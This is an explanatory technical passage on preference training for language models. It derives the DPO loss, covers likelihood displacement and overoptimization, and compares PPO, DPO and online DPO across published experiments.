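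By 2026, GRPO had become a common choice for reasoning models, but it had not fully replaced PPO. *MM-Doc-R1* still calls PPO the most widely adopted reinforcement learning method for language models and says GRPO is "gaining increasing traction". *Improving HPC Code Generation Capability of LLMs via Online Reinforcement Learning* calls PPO the standard algorithm but trains with GRPO. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (November 2026) links GRPO mainly to work on reasoning. Developers have also used group-based scoring with reward models trained on preferences, as in the *WorldPM* experiment. None of these papers counts how many models use each algorithm, so GRPO's share of preference training is unknown.

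## How DPO trains a model on preferences

DPO trains the policy on preference pairs without using a reward model or sampling new answers during training. Rafailov and colleagues derived it by analytically solving the objective it shares with PPO, then rearranging the solution into a loss on pairs.

### Deriving the loss

For a single prompt $x$, the best policy has the highest average of $r(x,y) - \beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over its own answers. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a quantity to minimise:

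$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

This would be a KL divergence if the terms in the denominator added up to 1 over all answers. Dividing each of them by their sum, the partition function $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, gives a proper probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

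The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence has its minimum value, zero, when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$.

Under $\pi^*$, an answer's probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model and one has a reward 0.5 higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, $\pi^*$ produces the higher-reward answer about 148 ($e^5$) times as often as the other. With $\beta = 0.5$, the ratio is only about 2.7.

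Nobody can compute this policy directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ answers of ten tokens alone. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta\,\big(\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The unknown $Z(x)$ is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley-Terry model, only the gap between two rewards matters. Both answers in a pair have the same prompt, so the two $\beta \log Z(x)$ terms cancel. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and making the human choices as probable as possible gives the DPO loss:

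$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta u_c - \beta u_r)\big]$$

where $u_c$ and $u_r$ are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers. An answer's log-ratio is the logarithm of its probability under $\pi_\theta$ divided by its probability under the reference model.

This is the loss used to train a reward model, with $\beta$ times a log-ratio in place of the score. Rafailov and colleagues call that quantity the implicit reward, $\hat r(x,y)$. Leaving out $\beta \log Z(x)$ changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy, because it shifts the reward of every answer to a prompt by the same amount. Their proof assumes that the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero.

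### What a training step does

For each pair, the developer computes the log-probability of both answers under both models. The gradient of the loss then determines how the policy's parameters change:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_r) - \hat r(x,y_c)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

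A step against this gradient raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected answer's. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ scales the step, as in reward-model training, but uses implicit rewards instead of scores. At the start, the policy is identical to the reference model, so all implicit rewards are zero and the factor is 0.5 for every pair. The factor falls to 0.38 when the chosen answer's implicit reward is 0.5 higher than the rejected answer's, and to 0.05 when it is 3 higher. It rises to 0.62 when the rejected answer's implicit reward is 0.5 higher.

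Without this weighting, training can ruin the model. Rafailov and colleagues tested a method that simply raises the likelihood of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones. Asked to summarise a Reddit post about a relationship, the resulting model wrote the word "when" dozens of times in a row.

The DPO paper uses $\beta = 0.1$ by default and 0.5 for summarization. The best reference model is the one that wrote the answers in the data. When that model is not available, the paper recommends first fine-tuning a model on the chosen answers and using it as the reference, so that the policy starts closer to the data.

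### Likelihood displacement

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so very different policies can have the same loss. The table shows two possible results for one pair, with $\beta = 0.1$.

| | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio of the chosen answer | +2 | −4 |
| Change in the chosen answer's probability | 7.4 times as likely | About 55 times less likely |
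| Log-ratio of the rejected answer | −3 | −9 |
| Change in the rejected answer's probability | 20 times less likely | About 8,100 times less likely |
| Margin between the implicit rewards | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss | 0.474 | 0.474 |

In result B, the policy is much less likely than before to write the answer that people preferred, yet the loss is as low as in result A. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this fall in the probability of chosen answers "likelihood displacement". Probabilities add up to 1, so any probability that the chosen and rejected answers lose goes to other answers. The displacement is benign if those answers are about as good as the chosen one, but Razin and colleagues call it catastrophic if they are much worse.

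They produced both kinds by training each model with DPO on a single prompt, with a one-token chosen answer and a one-token rejected answer. In each prompt, the model had to say whether it agreed with a statement. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Some of the tokens that gained |
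|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make it say "Yes" because of how language models score tokens. A model represents the text so far as one vector and each possible next token as another, and a token's score is the dot product of the two. DPO moves the text's vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Suppose each token's vector is a single number for how negative the word is: 2 for "Never", 1 for "No" and −1 for "Yes". "No" minus "Never" is −1, so a training step changes the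 scores of "Never", "No" and "Yes" in proportion to −2, −1 and +1. The score of "No" rises relative to "Never", which lowers the loss, but the score of "Yes" rises relative to both.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts which pairs will cause the problem. If $H_c$ and $H_r$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected answers, the score is

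$$\langle H_c, H_r \rangle - \lVert H_c \rVert^2$$

where the first term is the inner product of the two sums. A higher score means that the answers are more alike to the model. They trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The groups with the highest scores had the largest falls in the chosen answers' probability, and those with the lowest scores had increases. Counting how many edits would turn one answer into the other did not predict the falls.

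DPO can lower the probability of the preferred answers, an effect called likelihood displacement. "Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" reports that this became a safety problem when two chat models were trained to refuse unsafe prompts. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a refusal counted as better than a compliant answer. Both models already refused most of the prompts, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B. It fell by similar amounts on new prompts.

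Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised the refusal rates instead. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but the rates fell again above that. Problems arise when both answers in a pair deserve the same verdict. On-policy pairs are not harmful in themselves, since the model's own answers gave the safest results in *More is Less*.

A test in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* supports the same conclusion. Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on SafeRLHF, a dataset that marks each answer as safe or unsafe. Each row of the table adds a change to the setup in the row above. Separate models scored the results, and the helpfulness scores are relative to another published model.

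| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, starting from a model fine-tuned on other data | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| Fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers first | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Dropping pairs with two unsafe answers | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| Dropping pairs with two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |

Xu and colleagues attribute the gains from filtering to less noise and controversy in the data, but displacement could have contributed. The last row also shows that helpfulness dropped sharply under strict filtering, which removed the pairs with two safe answers. The model learns from those pairs which of two safe answers is more helpful.

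### Probability on answers outside the data

Xu and colleagues also used a three-answer example to argue that DPO can fail where PPO does not. The data contain one pair, in which answer 1 is preferred to answer 2.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy with the lowest possible DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Policy from PPO | 1 | 0 | 0 |

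If the policy writes answer 1 with probability $a$ and answer 2 with probability $b$, the DPO loss is $\log\big(1 + (b/a)^\beta\big)$. The loss is zero whenever $b = 0$ and $a > 0$, regardless of how often the policy writes answer 3. A policy that writes answer 3 nine times out of ten can therefore have zero loss, even though nobody judged that answer. PPO cannot produce this policy, because the reference model never writes answer 3 and the KL penalty for writing it would be infinite.

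They generalise this example by proving that every policy PPO can reach with a reward model fitted to the pairs also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot reach every policy that minimises the DPO loss.

The second half of the theorem depends on the zero in the table. A language model gives every answer a nonzero probability, and the derivation of DPO assumes this. Suppose the reference probabilities are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 instead. The policy that writes answer 3 nine times out of ten still has a DPO loss of zero, but PPO can now reach it too. With $\beta = 0.1$, this happens if the reward model scores answer 3 about 0.54 higher than answer 1. The single preference pair compares only the other two answers, so it doesn't rule out this difference in scores. When every answer has a nonzero reference probability, the two methods allow the same policies, at least if training is perfect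 and the models can represent any distribution.

In practice, training reaches some of these policies more easily than others. If the reward model gives answers 1 and 3 the same score, PPO raises the probability of answer 3 to only about 4%, because the KL penalty keeps it near its starting value. The DPO loss has no term for answer 3, so its probability depends on how changes to the other two answers affect it through the network's shared parameters.

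Xu and colleagues tested whether this happens in real training by giving small neural networks eight prompts and eight possible answers, with preference data for only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored some answers outside the data too highly, but PPO kept their probabilities low. This is better evidence against DPO than the theorem, although a problem with eight answers is much simpler than generating language.

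*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) presents a theoretical result that DPO leaves an answer's probability unchanged if the data do not contain that answer. This is hard to reconcile with the single-token tests, in which training on a pair made up of "No" and "Never" raised the probability of "Yes".

### Overoptimization without a reward model

A model trained with DPO can give worse answers as training continues, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues noticed a slight decline late in training in their dialogue experiment and asked whether overoptimization had caused it. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites two later studies in which the performance of both online and offline methods eventually declined as the policy moved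 away from the reference model. Offline methods such as DPO declined more.

They explain the difference by approximating the loss near the start of training. Let $\rho$ be the chosen answer's log-ratio minus the rejected answer's. For DPO, the loss on a pair is then approximately

$$L \approx 0.693 - \frac{\beta \rho}{2} + \frac{\beta^2 \rho^2}{8}$$

For the pair in the table on displacement, $\rho$ is 5 and $\beta$ is 0.1, so the loss is approximately $0.693 - 0.25 + 0.031 = 0.474$, which matches the exact loss to three decimal places. As the gap between the answers widens, the middle term lowers the loss and the last term raises it. The last term is the closest thing in DPO to a KL penalty.

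If the current policy had written both answers, the squared term would, on average, pull the policy in the same direction as a KL penalty does. But DPO normally uses a fixed set of answers from an earlier model. As the policy changes, the squared term still measures its movement only on those old answers, so the policy can drift on other answers without being penalized. PPO measures its penalty on new answers from the current policy, so the penalty applies to what the policy now writes. The squared term also does not change when the log-ratios of both answers shift by the same amount, so it is the same for log-ratios of −4 and −9 as for +2 and −3.

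Nguyen and colleagues propose multiplying each pair's loss by how likely the current policy is to write both answers, relative to the reference model. For log-ratios of +2 and −3, the weight is $e^{-1}$, or 0.37. For −4 and −9 it is $e^{-13}$, about two millionths, so the pair has almost no further effect. They also limit extreme weights to keep training stable. In their experiments, the method reduced overoptimization, especially when $\beta$ was small. Generating new answers during training would address the problem more directly, but it would require much of the extra work that DPO avoids.

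### Meta's adjustments for Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta used DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ and adjusted both the data and the loss. Meta trained mainly on the newest comparisons, so the squared term measured how far the policy moved on text it was still likely to write. Meta also discarded near-ties, which may have removed some of the similar pairs that cause displacement, although two answers can be equally good without being alike.

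Meta's first change to the loss was to leave out formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends an answer. These tokens appear in both the chosen and the rejected answer, so DPO pushes their probability up and down at the same time. Meta found that including them could make the model repeat itself at the end of an answer or stop abruptly.

Meta also added the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen answer, with a weight of 0.2:

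$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{SFT}}(y_c)$$

The extra term rises when the chosen answer becomes less likely, so results A and B in the earlier table no longer have the same loss. According to Meta, the term preserved the formatting of answers and stopped the chosen answers from losing probability. Meta gives no figures for the effect of each change.

Razin and colleagues tested a similar term in their refusal experiment. It prevented the fall in refusal rates, but removing pairs with similar answers raised the rates further. The term acts only on the chosen answer and does not change the conflicting signal from the pair.

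### Good chosen answers or a clear gap

Developers also have to decide where the two answers should come from. Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen answer matters most. They took the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after supervised fine-tuning and collected five answers to each of about 42,000 UltraFeedback prompts. A reward model ranked the answers, and they trained the model with DPO on different pairs. They tested the results on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often an AI judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model, and corrected the scores for answer length.

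| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | Grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 12.7 | 76.8 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 79.0 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 80.2 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 80.8 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 80.4 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 79.5 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 78.6 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 79.3 |

Raising the chosen answer's quality from low to best added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2. Changing the rejected answer changed the score by at most 2.9 points. On mathematics, the results varied little and in no clear order.

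In these combinations, a better chosen answer also means a wider gap, so Pan and colleagues ran another test to separate the two. When they held the gap almost constant, raising the quality of the chosen answers added 7.1 and 8.7 points in two comparisons. When they kept the chosen answers identical, widening the gap added 0.8 and 1.4 points. The changes in quality and gap were not equally large on the reward model's scale, but quality still had the larger effect per unit, adding between 2.3 and 4 points, compared with less than 1 for the gap.

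Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, started from the same Tülu 3 model and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They used a small model to write all the chosen answers and an even smaller one to write the rejected answers, without checking which were better. They compared the results with those from Tülu 3's own preference data, for which GPT-4o had picked the best answers from much stronger models at a cost of about $10,000. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks.

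| Chosen answers from | That model's own score | Rejected answers from | Tülu 3 after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 45.8 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.5 | Llama 3.2 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.5 | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 data | – | Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

The best of the cheap datasets matched the expensive one, although its chosen answers came from a model no better overall than the one being trained. Chosen answers from a model that scored 11 points lower still helped. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning the model to imitate the chosen answers of weaker models lowered its average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on pairs containing the same chosen answers raised it to 64.5.

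DPO teaches a model the difference between preferred and rejected answers, so it can push the model far beyond both. In a deliberately simple experiment, Geng and colleagues took a model that wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer and trained it with DPO to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two. The average rose to 81.1. Fine-tuning the original model on only the three-heading answers lowered the average to 4.4.

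A formula from Pan and colleagues predicts this kind of overshoot. If $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$ are the distributions of chosen and rejected answers, drawn independently, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Suppose a desirable feature appears in 60% of chosen answers and in 50% of both the rejected answers and the reference model's, and that the answers differ in no other way. With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy shows the feature 60% of the time, the same rate as in the chosen answers. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent $1/\beta$ is 10, and the policy shows the feature 98% of the time. Pan and colleagues use the case of $\beta = 1$ to argue that a model is unlikely to write much better answers than the chosen ones, but under their formula, the model can do so at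 the values of $\beta$ that developers normally use.

Geng and colleagues also tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, always using the larger model's answer as the chosen one. Results improved as the quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Raising the quality of the chosen answers helped until they were roughly as good as those of the model being trained, but made very little difference beyond that.

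Much of the apparent conflict comes from the teams testing different ranges of answer quality. Pan and colleagues picked weak answers for each prompt, some of them probably worse than what Tülu 3 would have written itself. Geng and colleagues also found that quality matters in that range, since answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter model helped less than the quality gap between the paired answers would predict. Weak pairs still helped in Pan and colleagues' tests, where pairs of low and worst answers raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.7 to 25.8. Both teams also found that widening the gap within a pair adds little once it is large enough.

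They do disagree on whether the quality of the chosen answers limits how well the trained model can perform, and here the evidence favours Geng and colleagues. Before DPO, Tülu 3 scored 76.0 on grade-school mathematics, and the Llama model that wrote the chosen answers scored 75.7. After DPO on those answers, Tülu 3 scored 81.5. A developer who has excellent answers still has reason to use them, especially if the model needs to score well with AI judges of chat.

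Training on better answers can even make a model worse. Pairing answers from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with answers from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one made Tülu 3 worse than it was before DPO. The probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers fell during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that both answers were much better than Tülu 3's own, so DPO taught it to avoid good behaviour, which would make this another case of likelihood displacement.

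### Where the rejected answers come from

Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the rejected answer matters little, but its source can still matter. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the common practice of using a stronger model's answer as the chosen one and the student's own answer as the rejected one. Their students were Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, first trained to imitate GPT-4o's solutions to programming problems. The DPO stage used 24,248 other problems. Every chosen answer was a GPT-4o solution that passed its tests, and every rejected answer failed at least one, so only the source of the rejected answers varied.

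Failures from smaller models worked better than the student's own in all 18 combinations, and they took much less compute to generate. For the 14-billion-parameter student, using a 3-billion-parameter model's failures added 3.1 percentage points on code and, in a separate experiment, 1.9 on mathematics. These gains are about as large as the biggest difference Pan and colleagues saw between rejected answers, although the benchmarks are not comparable.

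Cai and colleagues then tested why the smaller models' failures were useful. Replacing them with gibberish of the same length gave little benefit over further fine-tuning on the chosen answers. Real failures paired with the wrong problems beat gibberish by up to 1.28 points, and still beat it by up to 0.73 points when their code tokens were shuffled. Part of the benefit therefore comes from general features of code rather than the specific mistake.

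The likelihood of the rejected answer also matters. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote eight candidates per problem, the 14-billion-parameter student scored 63.14% if the rejected answers were failures that were unlikely under the reference model, and 61.88% if they were likely ones. A student's own failures are likely by definition, and after imitation training many may differ only slightly from a correct solution. This fits Razin and colleagues' warning about similar answers. But changes in the answers' likelihoods during training did not consistently predict which source of rejected answers would work best, so displacement may not be the main reason for the differences between sources.

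## PPO and DPO compared on the same data

PPO and DPO optimize the same objective, so a fair comparison gives them the same starting model and the same preference pairs. PPO did better in most such experiments, but using a good dataset instead of a poor one made a bigger difference. Much of PPO's advantage seems to come from training on answers the model generates during training, and DPO improves a great deal when it does the same.

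### One model, five datasets

Ivison and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 with both PPO and DPO on five datasets. They cut each dataset to 60,908 pairs, except Chatbot Arena, which had 20,465. For DPO, they trained the model directly on the pairs. For PPO, they fitted a reward model to the same pairs and had the policy answer prompts from the same dataset. The table gives each method's average over six categories, followed by PPO's score minus DPO's in four of them.

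| Dataset | DPO average | PPO average | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 |
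| Mean | 57.7 | 58.4 | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 |

PPO had the higher average on every dataset, and its mean lead of 0.7 points was statistically significant. The two methods scored almost the same in factual knowledge and instruction following, the two categories left out of the table.

PPO's safety lead comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, where it scored 12.1 points higher than DPO. On the other four datasets, it trailed DPO on safety by an average of 0.2 points. The Chatbot Arena safety gap also accounts for about 0.4 of PPO's 0.7-point overall lead. Training on Chatbot Arena votes made the model less safe with both methods, but safety fell less with PPO.

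The pattern was similar in coding. The model scored 45.1 before preference training, and afterwards averaged 46.4 with PPO and 43.5 with DPO. The 1.6-point drop under DPO therefore accounts for more than half of PPO's 2.9-point lead.

The two methods differed most on Nectar. DPO raised truthfulness from 56.6 to 68.1 but lost six points in coding, while PPO raised truthfulness only to 60.1 and kept coding steady. DPO may have moved the model further from its starting point, which could explain both the gain and the loss. The settings may also have suited Nectar badly, since Ivison and colleagues chose them in pilot runs on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. On those two datasets, PPO's lead was steadier, at about one point in reasoning and nearly two in coding, with no consistent difference in truthfulness.

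Models trained with PPO were far more likely to work through a problem step by step, even when the examples in the prompt did not, which may explain part of their lead in reasoning.

The choice of data mattered much more than the choice of algorithm. With either method, the average score was 6.3 points higher on the best dataset than on the worst, while switching from DPO to PPO never added more than 1.2 points. DPO on UltraFeedback improved the starting model's instruction-following score by 8.6 points.

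PPO does have one option that DPO lacks, which is to learn from a reward model larger than the policy. On UltraFeedback, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 64.1 with DPO, 64.9 with PPO and a reward model of its own size, and 65.8 with PPO and a 70-billion-parameter reward model. (Ivison and colleagues write that DPO did better on Llama 3, but their own scores show the reverse.)

These scores are from 2024, and newer models have long since overtaken the ones tested. The differences between methods are now more useful than the scores, but those differences may not carry over to a model with stronger fine-tuning.

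### Larger gaps in dialogue and code

Xu and colleagues, whose three changes made PPO more reliable, found a wider gap. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on HH-RLHF and scored its answers with a reward model that was not used in training. The supervised model scored 0.532, DPO 0.611 and PPO 0.718. When GPT-4 compared the PPO and DPO answers, it preferred PPO's in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, and called the rest ties.

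The size of the gap between PPO and DPO depends on the test. When GPT-4 judged each method's answers against the ones people chose in the dataset, PPO won 57% of comparisons and DPO won 55%. A reward model's score can favour PPO because PPO trains against its own reward model, and the two reward models may share some biases.

The safety experiment gives a clearer result. The table compares the SafeRLHF results for DPO from the previous section with those for PPO and repeated DPO, all scored the same way.

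| Starting model | Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on other data | DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| Fine-tuned on other data | PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| Also fine-tuned on SafeRLHF's safe answers | DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Also fine-tuned on SafeRLHF's safe answers | DPO, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| Also fine-tuned on SafeRLHF's safe answers | DPO repeated on new answers, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
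| Also fine-tuned on SafeRLHF's safe answers | PPO | 99.6% | +4.47 |

DPO's results depended heavily on how closely the starting model matched the data, while PPO produced a safe model from either starting point. In their main comparison, Xu and colleagues compared PPO with a DPO model trained without the pairs in which both answers were safe, which made DPO look less helpful than it could be. But even the most helpful DPO model in the table scored below PPO on both measures.

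For programming, tests replaced human judgement. DPO trained the model on pairs of its own programs, one that passed the tests and one that failed. If all five of the model's attempts at a problem failed, a correct solution from the dataset was the chosen answer. The table shows the percentage of APPS benchmark problems that each Code Llama model solved within five attempts.

| Parameters | Introductory: SFT | DPO on new answers | PPO | Competition: SFT | DPO on new answers | PPO |
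|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 30.0 | 20.9 | 29.4 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 13 billion | 33.7 | 33.0 | 36.4 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 34 billion | 38.6 | 34.2 | 44.4 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 9.1 |

DPO never improved on supervised fine-tuning, and PPO did so only in the two larger models.

On CodeContests, a harder benchmark, the model wrote meaningless fragments and solved no problems after one pass of DPO on the correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset. DPO on the model's own programs raised the solve rate to 3.2%, compared with 15.2% for the supervised model and 22.4% for PPO. Likelihood displacement is a plausible cause of DPO's poor results, since a correct program and a faulty one can be almost identical, but Xu and colleagues did not test for it.

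These results involve a nearly perfect reward, so they are weak evidence of how well PPO works with a reward model learned from human preferences. They also depend on careful tuning. With the largest model, the basic version of PPO did far worse than DPO on introductory problems, although it still beat DPO comfortably in dialogue.

### Meta's opposite finding for Llama 3

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta reports that DPO needed less compute for large models than PPO and similar algorithms, and performed better, especially on instruction-following tests such as IFEval. Meta gives no scores for the comparison, so other researchers can only speculate about why its result might differ from those of other studies.

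The most likely reason is that Meta trained DPO mainly on its newest comparisons, which removes much of the weakness that Xu and colleagues found. In their dialogue experiment, repeating DPO on the model's own new answers raised its score from 0.611 to 0.678, closing almost two thirds of the gap with PPO.

Differences in tuning could also explain the result. PPO has more settings to get wrong, as the basic version's poor performance on code shows, and Meta does not say how much effort it put into tuning each method.

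On competition problems in APPS, PPO's lead over DPO grew with model size, from about one percentage point in the smallest model to more than five in the largest. But PPO also needs more compute as models grow, because a larger model takes longer to write each new answer. At the scale of Meta's largest model, which had 405 billion parameters, a method that uses less compute leaves room for more experiments.

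The choice of test probably matters too. IFEval uses a program to check whether a model followed precise instructions, such as a minimum word count. Ivison and colleagues combined it with two versions of AlpacaEval in their instruction-following category, where PPO led DPO by only 0.1 points. But PPO led by 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and tended to do better on AlpacaEval 1. If the category is a plain average of the three tests, PPO must have scored at least three points lower than DPO on IFEval. Meta's finding may therefore agree with Ivison and colleagues' results on IFEval.

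### How iterative and online DPO work

DPO does not have to use a fixed set of pairs. In iterative DPO, as Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, describe it, training goes through these steps:

1. Fit a reward model to the original preference pairs.
2. Have the current policy write several answers to each prompt in a new batch.
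3. Score the answers with the reward model. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring answer the rejected one.
4. Train the policy on these pairs with the ordinary DPO loss.
5. Return to step 2 with the updated policy and more prompts.

If four answers score 0.4, 1.9, −0.3 and 1.1, for example, the second and third form the pair, and the other two go unused. People can also judge the answers, as they did for Llama 3.

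Iterative DPO usually trains on a large batch before it generates new answers, while online DPO generates them at every training step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (June 2026) notes that online DPO needs a reward model, which basic DPO does not, but doesn't need the value model that PPO uses. Mistral used online DPO for its Ministral 3 models.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how up to date the model that generates the training answers needs to be. They used two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, training one and generating answers with the other, and updated the second copy to match the first after every $s$ training steps. Training is online when $s = 1$, offline when the second copy is never updated, and what they call semi-online for values in between.

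They compared these versions of DPO with GRPO, a variant of PPO that replaces the value model with the average reward of a group of answers. A program checked answers to mathematics problems, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored answers to ordinary user requests. The table shows accuracy on Math500 for models trained on mathematics and scores on two chat tests for models trained on user requests.

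| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 as judge | Arena Hard, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

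Fresh answers made a large difference. The choice between DPO and GRPO mattered little. Their mathematics scores were within the margin of error, and neither had a clear lead in chat, where online DPO did better on AlpacaEval 2 and GRPO did better on Arena Hard.

In this experiment, offline DPO fell behind even though its pairs also came from the model's own answers. Those answers were written before training began and became outdated as the policy changed. On mathematics, updating the model that generated the answers once every 100 steps was enough to avoid this.

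The mathematics result also weakens the case that DPO is unsuited to tasks with checkable answers. Xu and colleagues sometimes paired a solution from the dataset with the model's own failures, which could have taught the model to recognise the source instead of the mistake. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped any problem the model never answered correctly. They also used a different model and different tasks, so this is only one possible reason for their better result.

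They did not train with PPO. PPO did only slightly better than GRPO in *AgentArk*, so online DPO would probably come close to PPO as well, but this is an inference.

### Why fixed pairs fall behind

The reward model in online training learns from the same preference pairs that offline DPO uses, so extra human judgements cannot explain the advantage of generating new answers.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, looked for one at Google DeepMind. They could not isolate the effect of new answers by comparing PPO with DPO, because the two have different losses. Instead, they ran one loss both ways. It was IPO, a relative of DPO with the form

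$$L = (\rho - c)^2$$

where $\rho$ is again the chosen answer's log-ratio minus the rejected answer's, and $c$ is a fixed target. DPO always gains something by widening the gap, while IPO stops at the target.

The researchers used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human labellers. They relabelled four datasets with it, then trained 770-million-parameter policies on the new labels. Offline training used the labelled pairs directly, while online training used a smaller preference model, fitted to the same pairs, to judge the policy's new answers. The 11-billion-parameter model judged the final results.

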